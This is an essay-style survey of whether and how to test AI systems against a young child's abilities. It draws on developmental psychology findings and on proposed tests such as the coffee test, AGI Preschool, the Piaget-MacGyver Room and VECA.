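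One reason to test for a child's abilities is that adult skills build on them. People learn to stack blocks before they learn to design bridges. Adams and colleagues' map of human-level intelligence runs from birth to adulthood for this reason. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, also base their levels of ability partly on the milestones of infant development. (The Tong test is a proposed test of AGI in a simulated world, and BIGAI's founder, Song-Chun Zhu, is a co-author.)

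However, machines don't have to learn things in the same order as people. Adams and colleagues did not specify an order, because some researchers start with perception and movement while others start with language and logic. AI has since proved famous conjectures without first learning physical skills such as stacking blocks. So a machine doesn't need a child's abilities before it can gain adult ones, at least in mathematics. This weakens the argument from foundations, but it also means a machine's success at adult work is poor evidence that it can do what a child does.

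Another reason is that young children can do a wide range of things before they start school. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) points out that children's competence doesn't come from extensive general knowledge, and that they get by in the real world "without needing to be rebooted, retrained or redesigned". Memorizing a lot of law can raise a person's score on a law exam, but there is much less to memorize for a test that a five-year-old can pass.

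Choosing a young child for the comparison limits what the child has studied, but not what the machine has. Psychology textbooks describe the best-known tests for children along with the right answers, and a language model may have read hundreds of such descriptions. ARC-AGI left out school knowledge for much the same reason, and its designers still suspect that developers trained models on similar puzzles. A child also has experience, about 22,000 hours of it by her fifth birthday if she is awake for 12 hours a day, but she hasn't spent that time practicing for the test.

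A young child is also a practical comparison because psychologists have been measuring children for more than a century. In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a scale with norms for each age, so a tester could compare a child with others of the same age. Adams and colleagues count the wide choice of such tests as an advantage of studying childlike abilities. Testers can find out what real four-year-olds do, whereas the "well-educated adult" on the Hendrycks test is partly hypothetical.

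But the norms are more useful for one ability at a time, and it would be a mistake to use them to give the machine an overall mental age. A system with the vocabulary of a ten-year-old and a newborn's ability to find a hidden toy might average out at five, but its abilities would be nothing like a five-year-old's.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. For example, a chess robot can easily choose moves good enough to beat a grandmaster, but it may have trouble picking up the pieces.

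Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas he thought abstract reasoning might be less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that reasoning isn't especially difficult and only seems so because humans haven't had time to get good at it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this explanation is incomplete, because communication is also old and computers are much better than people at exchanging information. In his view, evolution will have refined a skill only if it is old and being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. Communication doesn't meet the second condition well, because being good at it is little use if the others around you aren't. He also argues that evolution can't have given us the skills ready-made, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information,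 while the connections in a brain might hold 100,000 gigabytes. He concludes that evolution must have produced a good way of learning to see and move, which a child then uses.

On this account, people misjudge how hard a task is because they go by how far the best performers exceed everyone else. Walking across a cluttered room looks easy because almost everyone can do it, and mathematics looks hard because a few people are far better at it than the rest. Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The prediction has held up well so far. AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, but no public system can handle an open-ended range of household jobs.

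A shortage of data would produce much the same pattern, so the prediction doesn't show that evolution is the explanation. Developers have vast amounts of text and code to train on, but nobody has a comparable record of what hands feel when they open a jar. Erdil himself includes data among the things that make a task easier to automate.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is any general pattern. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he says that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it seems true because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 of each kind:

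| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 100 (such as playing tic-tac-toe) | 100 (such as playing soccer) |
| Hard for people | 100 (such as searching the web) | 100 (such as predicting stock prices) |

In this set of tasks, knowing that a task is hard for people doesn't help you predict whether it is hard for AI. But researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, because they are solved, or tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, because they seem hopeless. If you ignore those 200 tasks, every remaining task is either easy for people and hard for AI or hard for people and easy for AI.

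Narayanan also points out that recognizing objects in pictures was a standard example of the paradox until 2012, when computers suddenly got much better at it. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas before Moravec's book came out, but they took a long time to start using graphics chips to implement them. So a task that seems very hard for machines may only require better hardware.

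He is probably right that the paradox is a poor guide to the future. But testing machines for childlike abilities makes sense even without a general law. Some tasks are easy for children and hard for machines, so a tester can't infer from a machine's high score on adult tasks that it has a child's abilities. The list of such tasks may get shorter, as it did when machines learned to recognize objects, and a test made up only of what machines currently fail would soon be out of date.

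### If 100 tasks aren't enough, are 101?

Peng and colleagues argue that no fixed list of tasks can establish generality. If being able to do 100 tasks doesn't make a system general, they ask, why would 101? They conclude that a general system must be able to handle an infinite number of tasks that nobody defined beforehand, as they think humans can. In full, the argument seems to be:

1. A system that can do only one task isn't general.
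2. If a system that can do some number of tasks isn't general, being able to do one more won't make it general.
3. Therefore, no finite number of tasks makes a system general.

This has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. So a million grains aren't a heap either, which is absurd. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong, but almost all of them reject the conclusion.

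One common answer is that being a heap is a matter of degree. Generality seems to be a matter of degree too. If each of 10,000 varied tasks makes a system very slightly more general, no single task makes a noticeable difference, but together they make a very large one. People can also draw a line for convenience, as they do when they set a voting age even though people mature gradually.

Peng and colleagues could reply that generality, unlike a heap, requires infinity. They presumably mean that a person could do any of infinitely many tasks if it came up, since no one could actually perform infinitely many. Someone who did one task every second for 80 years would complete only about 2.5 billion.

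A system could solve infinitely many problems without being general. A program that adds whole numbers could do so with enough memory, and it is about as narrow as a program can be. Peng and colleagues' definition of a task has this difficulty. They define a task as a change from one set of conditions to another, such as from an empty cup to a full one, and their simulator would create new tasks by changing the objects and their positions. Since it could put the cup in infinitely many places, a robot that could only fill cups would be able to do infinitely many tasks.

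A system's generality depends on how different its tasks are and whether it can cope with one its developers didn't foresee. *Physical AI* (2026) argues similarly that a larger repertoire doesn't by itself show that a robot is general. The robot must also be able to use what it has learned in new situations, and learn more when that isn't enough, without anyone redesigning it for each task. The N + 1 argument is therefore right about systems whose developers write a separate program for each task on a list. Adding a hundred-and-first program to such a system doesn't help it with a task that isn't on the list.

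A test can check for this with a finite number of tasks, as long as the developers can't predict them. Suppose a tester draws 300 tasks at random from an enormous pool and a machine passes them all. A machine that could do only 99% of the pool would have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the tester can be fairly confident that this one can do more than 99%. Peng and colleagues accept that nobody can test infinitely many tasks, and propose using a finite number in scenes that the simulator creates anew each time.

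But the tester learns only about that pool of tasks. If every task takes place in a kitchen, 300 successes are weak evidence of how the machine would do in a playground. The argument also isn't specific to children. Someone could generate an endless supply of unfamiliar office tasks and test a machine on those.

### Does a machine need a body to acquire general intelligence?

People who argue for testing a machine against a young child usually add that the machine should have a body. Peng and colleagues accept a simulated body, as do Tan and Jaiswal in their definition of embodiment. The claim that AGI needs a body can mean that a machine needs one to acquire general intelligence, to have it, or to demonstrate it convincingly, and the evidence is different for each.

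Some researchers think AI can reach human-level general intelligence only if it is built with a physical body that can act on its surroundings, a hypothesis described in the survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025). Part of its appeal is that babies learn by doing. A baby who keeps dropping a spoon from her high chair can change how she drops it and see what happens. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that people are "active seekers of information", while a language model learns by passively predicting the next piece of text. Peng and colleagues mention studies in which earlier language models had trouble with tests of cause and effect designed for children, and think such tests may require exploration that reading cannot replace.

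Tan and Jaiswal add that language leaves out most of what it describes. "Pork belly can be eaten" assumes that someone has cooked it and that the eater has no allergy or religious objection. They also say that any explanation of whether a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of about that color. That may be so, but the person explaining needn't have eaten one. Most people who avoid poisonous mushrooms learned to do so from someone else. Even if someone needs a body to gain this knowledge first, the machine may not, because language models learn from the writing of people with bodies.

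Turing wasn't worried that his child machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. He thought Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller could walk and touch things, and her teacher spelled words into her hand. Children with some forms of spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, never walk but generally develop normal intelligence. They are better evidence than Stephen Hawking, who grew up able-bodied, but they can still see, hear and feel. Nobody has ever grown up without a body, so human cases can't show whether a mind needs one to develop a child's intelligence.

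AI models provide a more direct test. Models trained mainly on text and images can converse, prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, and learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. They can therefore acquire a great deal of intelligence without a body. No model can yet solve every kind of problem that people can, so some kinds may require a body to learn. Catching a ball is a likely candidate, though practicing with a simulated body might be enough.

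A group at the University of Southern California is interested in bodies for a different reason. Living things have to keep their internal condition stable and judge risks to survive, and the group thinks AI might behave better if it had something similar built in. One member, Kadambi, told the USC Chan Division that embodiment "may be what bridges that gap" between processing power and more meaningful understanding. That is a hypothesis, and a program could presumably monitor its own condition without a physical body.

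### Does it need one to have general intelligence?

Turing liked typed conversation because it separated physical abilities from intellectual ones. He didn't want to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out movement and touch for a similar reason, and most of the other definitions of AGI don't require physical skill.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that leaving out physical tasks is a choice about which tasks are valuable, and that physical tasks seem no harder to measure than others. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection to the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If so, researchers made the standard easier after machines failed to meet it, whereas critics usually complain that the standard gets harder once machines meet it. That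 doesn't make the newer definitions wrong, but it is a reason to ask for a justification other than convenience.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that general intelligence doesn't depend on physical ability, using Stephen Hawking as an example. Hawking was able-bodied in his youth, which bears on how he acquired his intelligence but not on whether he still had it at sixty, when he was paralyzed. Another of the paper's examples is the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. Nobody thinks humans lack general intelligence because they can't do this.

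The same reasoning applies to a machine. If a robot could do everything a person can, and its owner disconnected its arms, legs and cameras and left it with only a keyboard connection, it could no longer make coffee. But it would still know how, it could tell someone else what to do, and it could make coffee again once it was reconnected. It would be strange to say that it had stopped being intelligent in the meantime.

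Tan and Jaiswal consider the objection that navigation and control of movement belong to robotics rather than AGI. They reply that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language, until only abstract planning was left. They add that even abstract planning has to take the body into account, because a robot can't plan a route without knowing whether it will fit under a beam or whether the floor will hold it. But a planner can know these things about a body that isn't its own. For example, a dispatcher can plan a truck's route if she knows the height of the bridges along it. A mind with no way to receive or send information would be useless, but a keyboard is enough to prevent that.

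Both papers also appeal to usefulness. Peng and colleagues say that AGI is supposed to serve people, so it must be able to take part in daily life and industry. Tan and Jaiswal say it would be much less useful if it couldn't do a broad range of things in the real world, though they admit that this may be their least interesting argument. But someone can become less useful without becoming less intelligent, like a surgeon who injures her hands.

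A machine doesn't need a body to have general intelligence unless the definition requires one. Anyone who cares mainly about physical work can use a separate name, such as "physical AGI", the term *Physical AI* uses.

### Does it need one to demonstrate general intelligence?

Tan and Jaiswal's main argument starts from the lack of a generally accepted test for AGI. Without one, a machine will count as AGI only when enough experts are convinced. They say that neither superhuman chess nor high scores on law exams convinced people. Good answers to written questions about common sense would convince some. But they think most careful researchers would remain unconvinced until an AI system had successfully controlled a robot in the real world for a long time, without anyone arranging the conditions.

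The argument has had mixed results as a prediction. Several prominent people announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived, without requiring a robot. Many other researchers disagreed, but often because the systems worked unreliably or learned poorly rather than because they lacked a body. The argument also doesn't work by elimination alone, because people who were unconvinced by every earlier achievement might also be unconvinced by a robot's success.

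A better reason to want a physical test is that the real world is hard to prepare for. A language model can recite instructions for making coffee because it has read many of them. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen also requires noticing that the coffee maker isn't plugged in or that the milk has gone off, and no two attempts are quite the same. Peng and colleagues use scenes like this to test whether a machine notices what needs doing without being told. Their examples include a crying baby on the floor, a cup too near the edge of a table, and a small child who asks for sharp scissors.

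Success in such a test would be strong evidence, but failure would be harder to interpret. A robot might drop a cup because of poor judgment or poor motor control. Adams and colleagues suggest letting a human stand in for abilities such as vision and fine movement until machines are good enough at them. For example, a model could watch through a camera and tell a volunteer what to do in the kitchen. This would test its grasp of everyday physical problems without requiring it to move anything itself. The volunteer would have to be careful not to fill in steps the model left out, since anyone told to "pour the milk" will take the cap off first without thinking.

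It is still plausible that a machine needs some kind of body to demonstrate general intelligence convincingly, in the limited sense that nobody can be sure it can solve everyday physical problems until it has tried some. The body could be simulated or borrowed. A simulation is cheaper and safer, but Tan and Jaiswal wouldn't accept it as final proof, because they think the real world presents difficulties that no simulation does. Even after a perfect score on the Tong test, they would still want to see the machine tested in a real robot.

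A physical test could also use an adult job such as plumbing, but a machine that failed it might only lack training that most adults lack too. A lack of special training wouldn't explain a failure to put away toys, which almost everyone can do by the age of five. Young children are also fairly clumsy, so their tasks require less dexterity than a plumber's, though still more than many robots have.

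## What range of problems can a young child solve?

Even to put away toys, a child has to understand that a car is still in the box after the lid goes on, that a ball can't pass through the side, and that her brother will be upset if she takes his tower apart. Developmental psychologists have spent decades studying when children know such things and whether they have to learn all of them.

### What children start with

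In *Core knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) argue that the human mind builds on a few separate systems, which they call core knowledge. Four of these represent objects, agents and their actions, number, and space. They suspect there is a fifth for social partners.

The object system leads infants to expect that things hold together, move along unbroken paths and affect each other only by touching. Infants can track about three objects at a time, and they don't have a similar system for sand or liquids. The system for agents leads them to expect that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. The number system is approximate, so a six-month-old can tell 8 dots from 16 but not from 12. Young children who lose their bearings in a room use the shape of the walls to recover them, and sometimes ignore that one wall is a different color. As for social partners, one-year-olds in Boston watched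 an English speaker and a French speaker eat different foods, and tended to reach for the English speaker's.

Babies can't describe what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains the usual method. The experimenter shows a baby one scene until the baby loses interest, then shows a new one, such as a solid object that seems to pass through another. If the baby looks longer at the new scene, she has noticed a difference. According to *A cross-cultural investigation of people’s intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, studies of this kind find core abilities at about ten weeks on average. The adults in that paper's own study guessed that these abilities appear at two and a half years. Babies don't reliably reach for hidden objects until about nine months, when they have better control of their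 arms.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is innate. Spelke and Kinzler point out that newborn babies and newly hatched chicks have some of the object abilities before they have seen anything. Monkeys' abilities have similar limits, and so do those of the Pirahã and Munduruku, two remote Amazonian peoples. Critics reply that four-month-olds have already had four months of practice, and that looking longer at a scene doesn't show that a baby understands what is wrong with it. Some reject the division between nature and nurture because experience begins in the womb. Spelke, in *Précis of What Babies Know*, also counts prenatal experience among the sources of human knowledge. Later experience matters for the proposed fifth system. Three-month-olds generally prefer to look at faces of their own race, but Israeli babies from African families, who see many white faces, show no consistent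 preference.

A four-year-old can do much the same things whichever side of this dispute is right. But her learning is less impressive if evolution supplied much of her knowledge of objects, because her own experience then accounts for only part of that knowledge.

### Objects and causes

By three or four, children can use what they know about objects to work out events they didn't see. Civelek, Völter and Seed (2021) covered two cups with foil in *What happened?*. Behind a barrier, an experimenter broke the covers one at a time, one while hiding a reward and the other with a stick. The children saw the cups after each event, so a child who remembered which event came first could tell where the reward was. Reversing the order confused three-year-olds, but four-year-olds still did better than chance.

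The best-known experiments on causes use a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. An experimenter secretly controls the box. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes how Alison Gopnik and colleagues used it with children aged two to four. In one condition, block A set off the machine by itself and block B didn't, and then the two together set it off twice. The children concluded that only A was a blicket. In the other, A worked three times by itself, while B failed once and then worked twice, and the children said both were blickets.

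In both conditions, the machine lit up two of the three times B was on it, so a child who only counted how often B went with the light would have given the same answer in both. The children seem to have understood that A alone could explain the light in the first condition. Most children can make this inference by 19 months, according to *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability*. By two, most can also make a less direct inference, that B must be the blicket if A and B set off the machine together but A fails alone.

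Children sometimes do better than adults. *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (Gopnik, 2020) describes an experiment in which some participants saw evidence that a machine needed a combination of blocks to set it off. They then saw a pattern that fit either this rule or the more familiar one, that single blocks work, and had to set off the machine with new blocks. Preschoolers usually tried the right combination, whereas adults tended to fall back on the single-block rule. Most earlier studies of this kind had used children from fairly well-off families, as Wente and colleagues (2017) point out, but the result also held for low-income children in Peru and the United States.

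Reasoning about chance is harder. *The Development of Diagnostic Reasoning about Uncertain Events between Ages 4–7* mentions experiments in which children had to predict whether a spinner would land on black or white. Children under six guessed at random, regardless of how much of the spinner was black, although other studies have found some grasp of probability a little earlier.

### Other people's beliefs

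In the standard false-belief task, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved.

*The medium helps the message* reports success rates of 34% at age three, 57% at four and 84% at five on three tasks of this type. Guessing between two places would give 50%, so the three-year-olds weren't just guessing; they tended to choose the place where the object really was. *Procedural Metacognition and False Belief Understanding in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* found almost the same rates at three and four, but 75% at five.

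Japanese children pass later than children elsewhere. In *Preschoolers' Development of Theory of Mind*, 4 of 28 three-year-olds, 7 of 28 four-year-olds, 13 of 27 five-year-olds and 19 of 27 six-year-olds answered correctly. It seems unlikely that Japanese five-year-olds are much worse at understanding other people than their peers elsewhere, so some of the gap may come from the task or its wording.

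The wording of false-belief questions affects the results. In *False belief understanding and “cool” inhibitory control in 3-and 4-years-old Italian children*, 68% of four-year-olds could say what they themselves had wrongly believed about a container of candy, but only 38% could answer the question about someone else. Three-year-olds can do well if an adult tells them that a puppet is mistaken and asks them to work out where something really is, though those who did this in *Epistemology for Beginners* got only 22% right on standard tasks.

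Passing the false-belief task may not prove much either. *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) discusses the strange finding that children who have just mastered the task begin to fail an easier version, in which Sally is right about where the marble is. One explanation is that they use a shortcut, assuming that someone who can see a thing will find it and that anyone else will look in the wrong place. This gives the right answer in the standard task without any thought about beliefs. The other explanation is that they understand beliefs but are puzzled that an adult would ask such an obvious question.

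### Using tools and inventing them

The gap between what young children can learn and what they can come up with alone is largest with tools. The main test is based on a New Caledonian crow named Betty, who bent a wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket out of a tube. Psychologists then gave children the same problem, with a pipe cleaner instead of wire and a sticker in the bucket as the reward.

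Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011), in *Making tools isn’t child’s play*, found that four- to seven-year-olds chose a hook over a straight pipe cleaner when both were available, but three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make one. Cutting, Apperly and Beck (2011), in *Why do Children Lack the Flexibility to Innovate Tools?*, tried to find out why. They gave each child a minute with the materials, and added a second task in which the child had to straighten a bent pipe cleaner to push a ball out of a tube. These are the results of their larger experiment, before anyone showed the children what to do:

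| Age | Bent a hook | Straightened a pipe cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 3 of 44 (7%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| 6 to 7 | 20 of 48 (42%) | 34 of 48 (71%) |

Telling the children to "make something" didn't help, so their failure probably didn't come from thinking they weren't allowed to change the materials. But once an adult bent another pipe cleaner in front of them, almost all of them could do it. Cutting and colleagues suggest that the problem is hard because it is "ill-structured". The child knows her starting point and her goal, but nobody has given her a set of options, so she has to think of the steps in between. In *The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation* (2014), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, younger children couldn't put the parts of the solution together even when they had been given all of them.

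Success rates vary widely between studies. Neilson, Cutting and Tecwyn (2026), in *Can object exploration or explanation-generation facilitate innovative problem-solving?*, cite rates of 8% to 20% for four- and five-year-olds, but also one study that found 44%. In their own experiment, 48% of 83 children aged five to seven made a hook, and encouraging them to explore the materials or explain their ideas made no significant difference. In another study they cite, children aged three to five were more than nine times as likely to make a hook if they could see a hook shape. Rawlings mentions that almost a third of 11-year-olds failed in the early British studies.

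Children also have trouble with a task based on Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher, in which they must drop heavy objects into a tube of water to raise a floating reward. Neilson and colleagues cite a study in which children of five to seven typically needed five attempts, and an average of 20 when some of the objects floated.

### Words and rules from very little language

Young children can learn something about a word from very few examples. In a 1978 experiment, Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett had an adult ask three- and four-year-olds for "the chromium tray, not the blue one". The chromium tray was olive green. Many of the children later remembered something about the word, such as that it was a color, but few had learned exactly which color.

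Young children also learn rules they can apply to words they have never heard. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of a birdlike creature and told them it was a "wug". When she showed them two, most preschoolers called them "wugs", a word they can't have been repeating from memory. Children of two and three also invent words when they need them. *Where innovations flourish* gives the example of a child saying "I can button it" instead of "I can turn it on".

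Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates how much language young children hear. A child who hears a lot of talk gets about a million words a month, or 60 million by her fifth birthday. One who hears little might get 6 million. Frank puts GPT-3's training data at about 500 billion tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At a million words a month, a child would need about 42,000 years to hear that much. Developers have trained more recent models on as many as 10 trillion.

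Even the child who has heard 6 million words can learn a new board game at school. Frank considers three explanations, which could all be true:

- Evolution prepared her for learning, whether by giving her core knowledge or in some less specific way.
- She can see, touch and taste many of the things people talk about.
- Much of the language she hears is simplified and addressed to her, and she can answer back.

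Some of the gap may also come from unequal tests, since researchers usually give language models hard reasoning problems and children simple ones with plenty of help. But Frank expects a gap to remain with fairer tests, because adults can pass most of the models' tests after hearing and reading far fewer words. Word counts also leave out nearly everything a child sees and does in her 22,000 waking hours, so showing that she needs little language doesn't establish that she needs little experience.

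### Planning, attention and conservation

Young children are bad at planning. Neilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which most four- and five-year-olds struggled with a physical puzzle that required planning before acting, while nine- and ten-year-olds could plan several steps ahead.

Young children also find it hard to control their attention or abandon a strategy. If an experimenter asks three-year-olds to sort cards by color and then to switch to shape, many keep sorting by color, even though they can repeat the new rule. Most can switch by age five. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving are not predicted by divergent thinking* found that children's scores on tests of this control didn't predict which of them would make a hook, although weak control would be an obvious explanation for failing the hook task.

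Young children's most famous failures come from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's conservation tasks. An adult sets out two equal rows of counters, and the child agrees that they have the same number. The adult then spreads out one row and asks again. Most four- and five-year-olds say that the longer row has more. They also say that there is more juice after someone pours it into a taller, thinner glass. Most children stop making these mistakes at about six or seven, somewhat earlier for counters than for liquids.

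Piaget took these mistakes as evidence that children under about seven can't yet reason logically about quantities. IBE-UNESCO's *Cognitive development* reports the common criticism that he underestimated what even infants know about the physical world. His method may also have caused some of the failures, because an adult who asks the same question twice seems to hint that the first answer was wrong. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty" teddy bear mess up the row, which gave the adult a reason to ask again, and many more children gave the right answer.

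### Childhood as a time to explore

Gopnik thinks children's strengths and weaknesses are linked. Human childhood is long and takes a lot of energy. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, but human children can't support themselves until at least 15, even in foraging societies. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the energy the child burns at rest, compared with around 20% for an adult's. Gopnik suggests that this arrangement evolved because it gives children years to explore while others feed them.

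She compares this to a method that computer scientists use to search for good solutions. A program that accepts only small improvements may get stuck on a poor solution, like a hiker in fog who always walks uphill and stops on a small hill with a mountain behind it. The program does better if it begins with large, fairly random jumps and gradually makes smaller ones. On this view, childhood is the period of large jumps, and an adult's focus and planning would get in the way.

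In one of her lab's experiments, participants could put blocks on a machine, where some blocks earned rewards and others lost them. For example, black striped blocks lost rewards, but white striped blocks and black spotted ones earned them. After one bad result, adults tended to avoid every black block, so they never found out that some of them earned rewards. Preschoolers kept trying everything and learned the real rule, though they lost some rewards in the process.

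Gopnik admits that adults almost always do better on laboratory tasks, and that exceptions like this one are hard to find. Her theory can also account for the hook task, because making a useful tool requires imagining unusual possibilities, which children are good at, but also picking one that will work and carrying it out. But *Computational Approaches Reveal Developmental Shifts in Exploratory Play* describes research in which older children explored more widely and younger ones were more likely to repeat themselves. Even if children do explore more, nobody is sure why this changes as they grow up, as *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* notes.

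Her account also conflicts with a strong version of core knowledge. She says that being born with elaborate, specialized knowledge suits chickens, which mature quickly and live in fairly predictable surroundings. Humans have to cope with whatever culture they are born into, so it makes sense to begin with broad learning abilities. Spelke and Kinzler might reply that a few core systems leave plenty to learn.

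### Why the range has no sharp edge

A list of what four-year-olds can do is a list of what some proportion of them did in particular experiments. Children differ, partly because of the people around them. Bergelson and colleagues (2023) studied recordings of 1,001 children up to the age of four and found that those who heard more adult talk also spoke more. Their mothers' level of education made no significant difference to how much the children spoke.

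Only some results hold across cultures. Like British children, children in San communities in southern Africa and in rural Indigenous Australian communities rarely invent the hook. Lew-Levy, Pope, Haun and colleagues (2021) think this could mean that invention develops late everywhere, but the test might also be flawed. Most researchers have looked for core knowledge in babies from only a few cultures, according to *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition*.

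Young children often solve problems with help from adults. *Children’s limited tooling ability in a novel concurrent tool use task* points out that a child may be able to make all the movements needed to tie her shoelaces, but is unlikely to learn how unless someone shows her. Adults can also mislead children. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* found that preschoolers may abandon a guess when an adult who seems to know the answer asks a neutral question about it.

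Whether a problem is in the child's range depends on how many children have to solve it and how much help they can have. If at least half of them must succeed, making a hook is outside the range of four- and five-year-olds when they have to think of it themselves, but well inside it when they can watch someone do it once. The child's range includes problems she can solve without training on each one, and it isn't obvious whether a single demonstration counts as training.

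The table shows roughly what most children in these studies could and couldn't do. The ages would shift with a different group of children or a different way of asking.

| Age | Most can | Most can't yet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Work out which block sets off a machine, or copy an adult who makes a hook | Predict that Sally will look in the wrong place |
| 4 | Choose a hook over a straight tool, or use broken foil to find a reward | Plan several steps before acting |
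| 5 | Switch from sorting by color to sorting by shape, or predict where Sally will look (later in Japan) | See that spreading out counters doesn't change their number |
| 6 | Straighten a pipe cleaner to reach a ball without being shown | Reliably invent a hook |

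## How do tests of childlike competence work?

Anyone who gives a machine a child's problems has to decide what body it gets and what counts as success. A psychologist needs only a tube and a sticker to test whether a four-year-old can get the sticker out of the tube, but a machine may have no hands, or hands that can't hold a tube. Researchers have tried several test designs since 2007, mostly in simulated worlds.

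### The coffee test

The coffee test comes from a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Adams and colleagues turned this into a procedure. The robot starts outside, rings or knocks, and explains itself to whoever answers. Once the householder invites it in, it must find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's developers and no special knowledge of robotics.

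Adams and colleagues think it would be very hard to cheat on this test. Developers could store a list of every coffee maker on the market, but they couldn't program the exact movements for every combination of machine, jar and counter. They argue that the only efficient approach would be to build a robot that can learn any similar chore.

The coffee test is a test for an older child, so a robot could fail it and still have a four-year-old's abilities. Adams and colleagues say that most 10-year-olds can make coffee reliably with a little experience, and that a week's practice in different homes would prepare them for almost any kitchen.

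McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, objects to all tests that consist of a single pass-or-fail task. A robot that never finds the doorbell gets the same result as one that spills the coffee on its way to the living room, so the test can't show progress. Passing also wouldn't prove that the robot's intelligence is general. This second objection is slightly overstated for the coffee test, which contains dozens of smaller problems that vary from house to house. But developers who know the task in advance can spend years working only on kitchens.

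### AGI Preschool

Ben Goertzel wanted a way to measure systems that are still far from passing such a test. In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), he wrote that judging whether an early system is getting closer to human-level AGI is much harder than recognizing human-level AGI once someone has built it. He proposed a set of AGI Preschool Tests, or "AIP Tests", for systems with a physical or simulated body. In *AGI Preschool* (2009), Bugaj and Goertzel developed this into a setting for both teaching and testing, loosely modeled on real preschools.

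Adams and colleagues suggest five activity areas to start with:

- a table with blocks of various shapes and sizes
- a circle of chairs where people talk with the machine
- a collection of objects for practicing looking and handling
- a space with chests of balls to kick or throw, alone or with others
- a drama area for watching and acting out movements and roles

The proposed preschool test would not copy a real preschool exactly, because a robot's body can do different things from a child's. The machine would only need to show abilities similar to a child's, not behave exactly like one.

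*Paper Summary*, an online review of the proposal, lists sample tasks such as writing instructions, analyzing how a machine works, reviewing a piece of music, inventing a mime to explain something, and coaching someone else. Some of the tasks are well beyond preschool level, since few four-year-olds could write instructions. The reviewer's main criticism was that the tests assumed language ability, when learning language was the biggest challenge. That criticism is now outdated, because language is one of the things machines do best.

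Proponents favor a preschool over the Turing test partly because the Turing test requires an adult's knowledge. Every early system fails it, so developers learn little about which one is closest. Programs can also fool the judges. The review mentions a chatbot that posed as a Russian teenager still learning English, which gave it an excuse for odd answers. In a preschool, a teacher can also watch how the machine learns a skill.

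But developers could game a preschool test by writing a separate program for each activity, plus a switch that selects the right one. Adams and colleagues recommend a few dozen fairly broad, related tasks in a preschool that the developers haven't seen. This makes the trick harder, though a system with enough programs might still do well. Goertzel has also written notes on giving early AGI systems the WPPSI, the main IQ test for young children.

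### The Piaget-MacGyver Room

Selmer Bringsjord, who helped devise the Lovelace test, proposed another design with John Licato in a chapter of Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). As McPherson describes it, a room contains a fixed set of objects, which the agent knows beforehand. The agent has general intelligence if and only if it can pass any test someone could construct from those objects. The room is partly named after MacGyver, the television hero who gets out of trouble with whatever is lying around.

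Because the test covers any task that the objects in the room allow, one failure is enough to show that a system falls short, but no number of successes can show that it passes. The range of possible tasks depends heavily on the objects. A room with only a ball allows few, while a pencil and paper would allow most of mathematics. RAIR Lab's *PAGI World* describes a two-dimensional simulation, built by Bringsjord's laboratory, where researchers could create such tasks and compare AI systems on them.

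### VECA: a toddler test in a simulated body

*VECA* (Park, Oh and Lee, 2022) adapts the Bayley scales, which psychologists use to measure the development of children from 1 to 42 months old. The cognitive scale has 81 items, such as looking at an object, stirring with a spoon, fitting shapes into a board and understanding the idea of "one". Park and colleagues built simulated versions of all 81, with a simulated caregiver to give the instructions.

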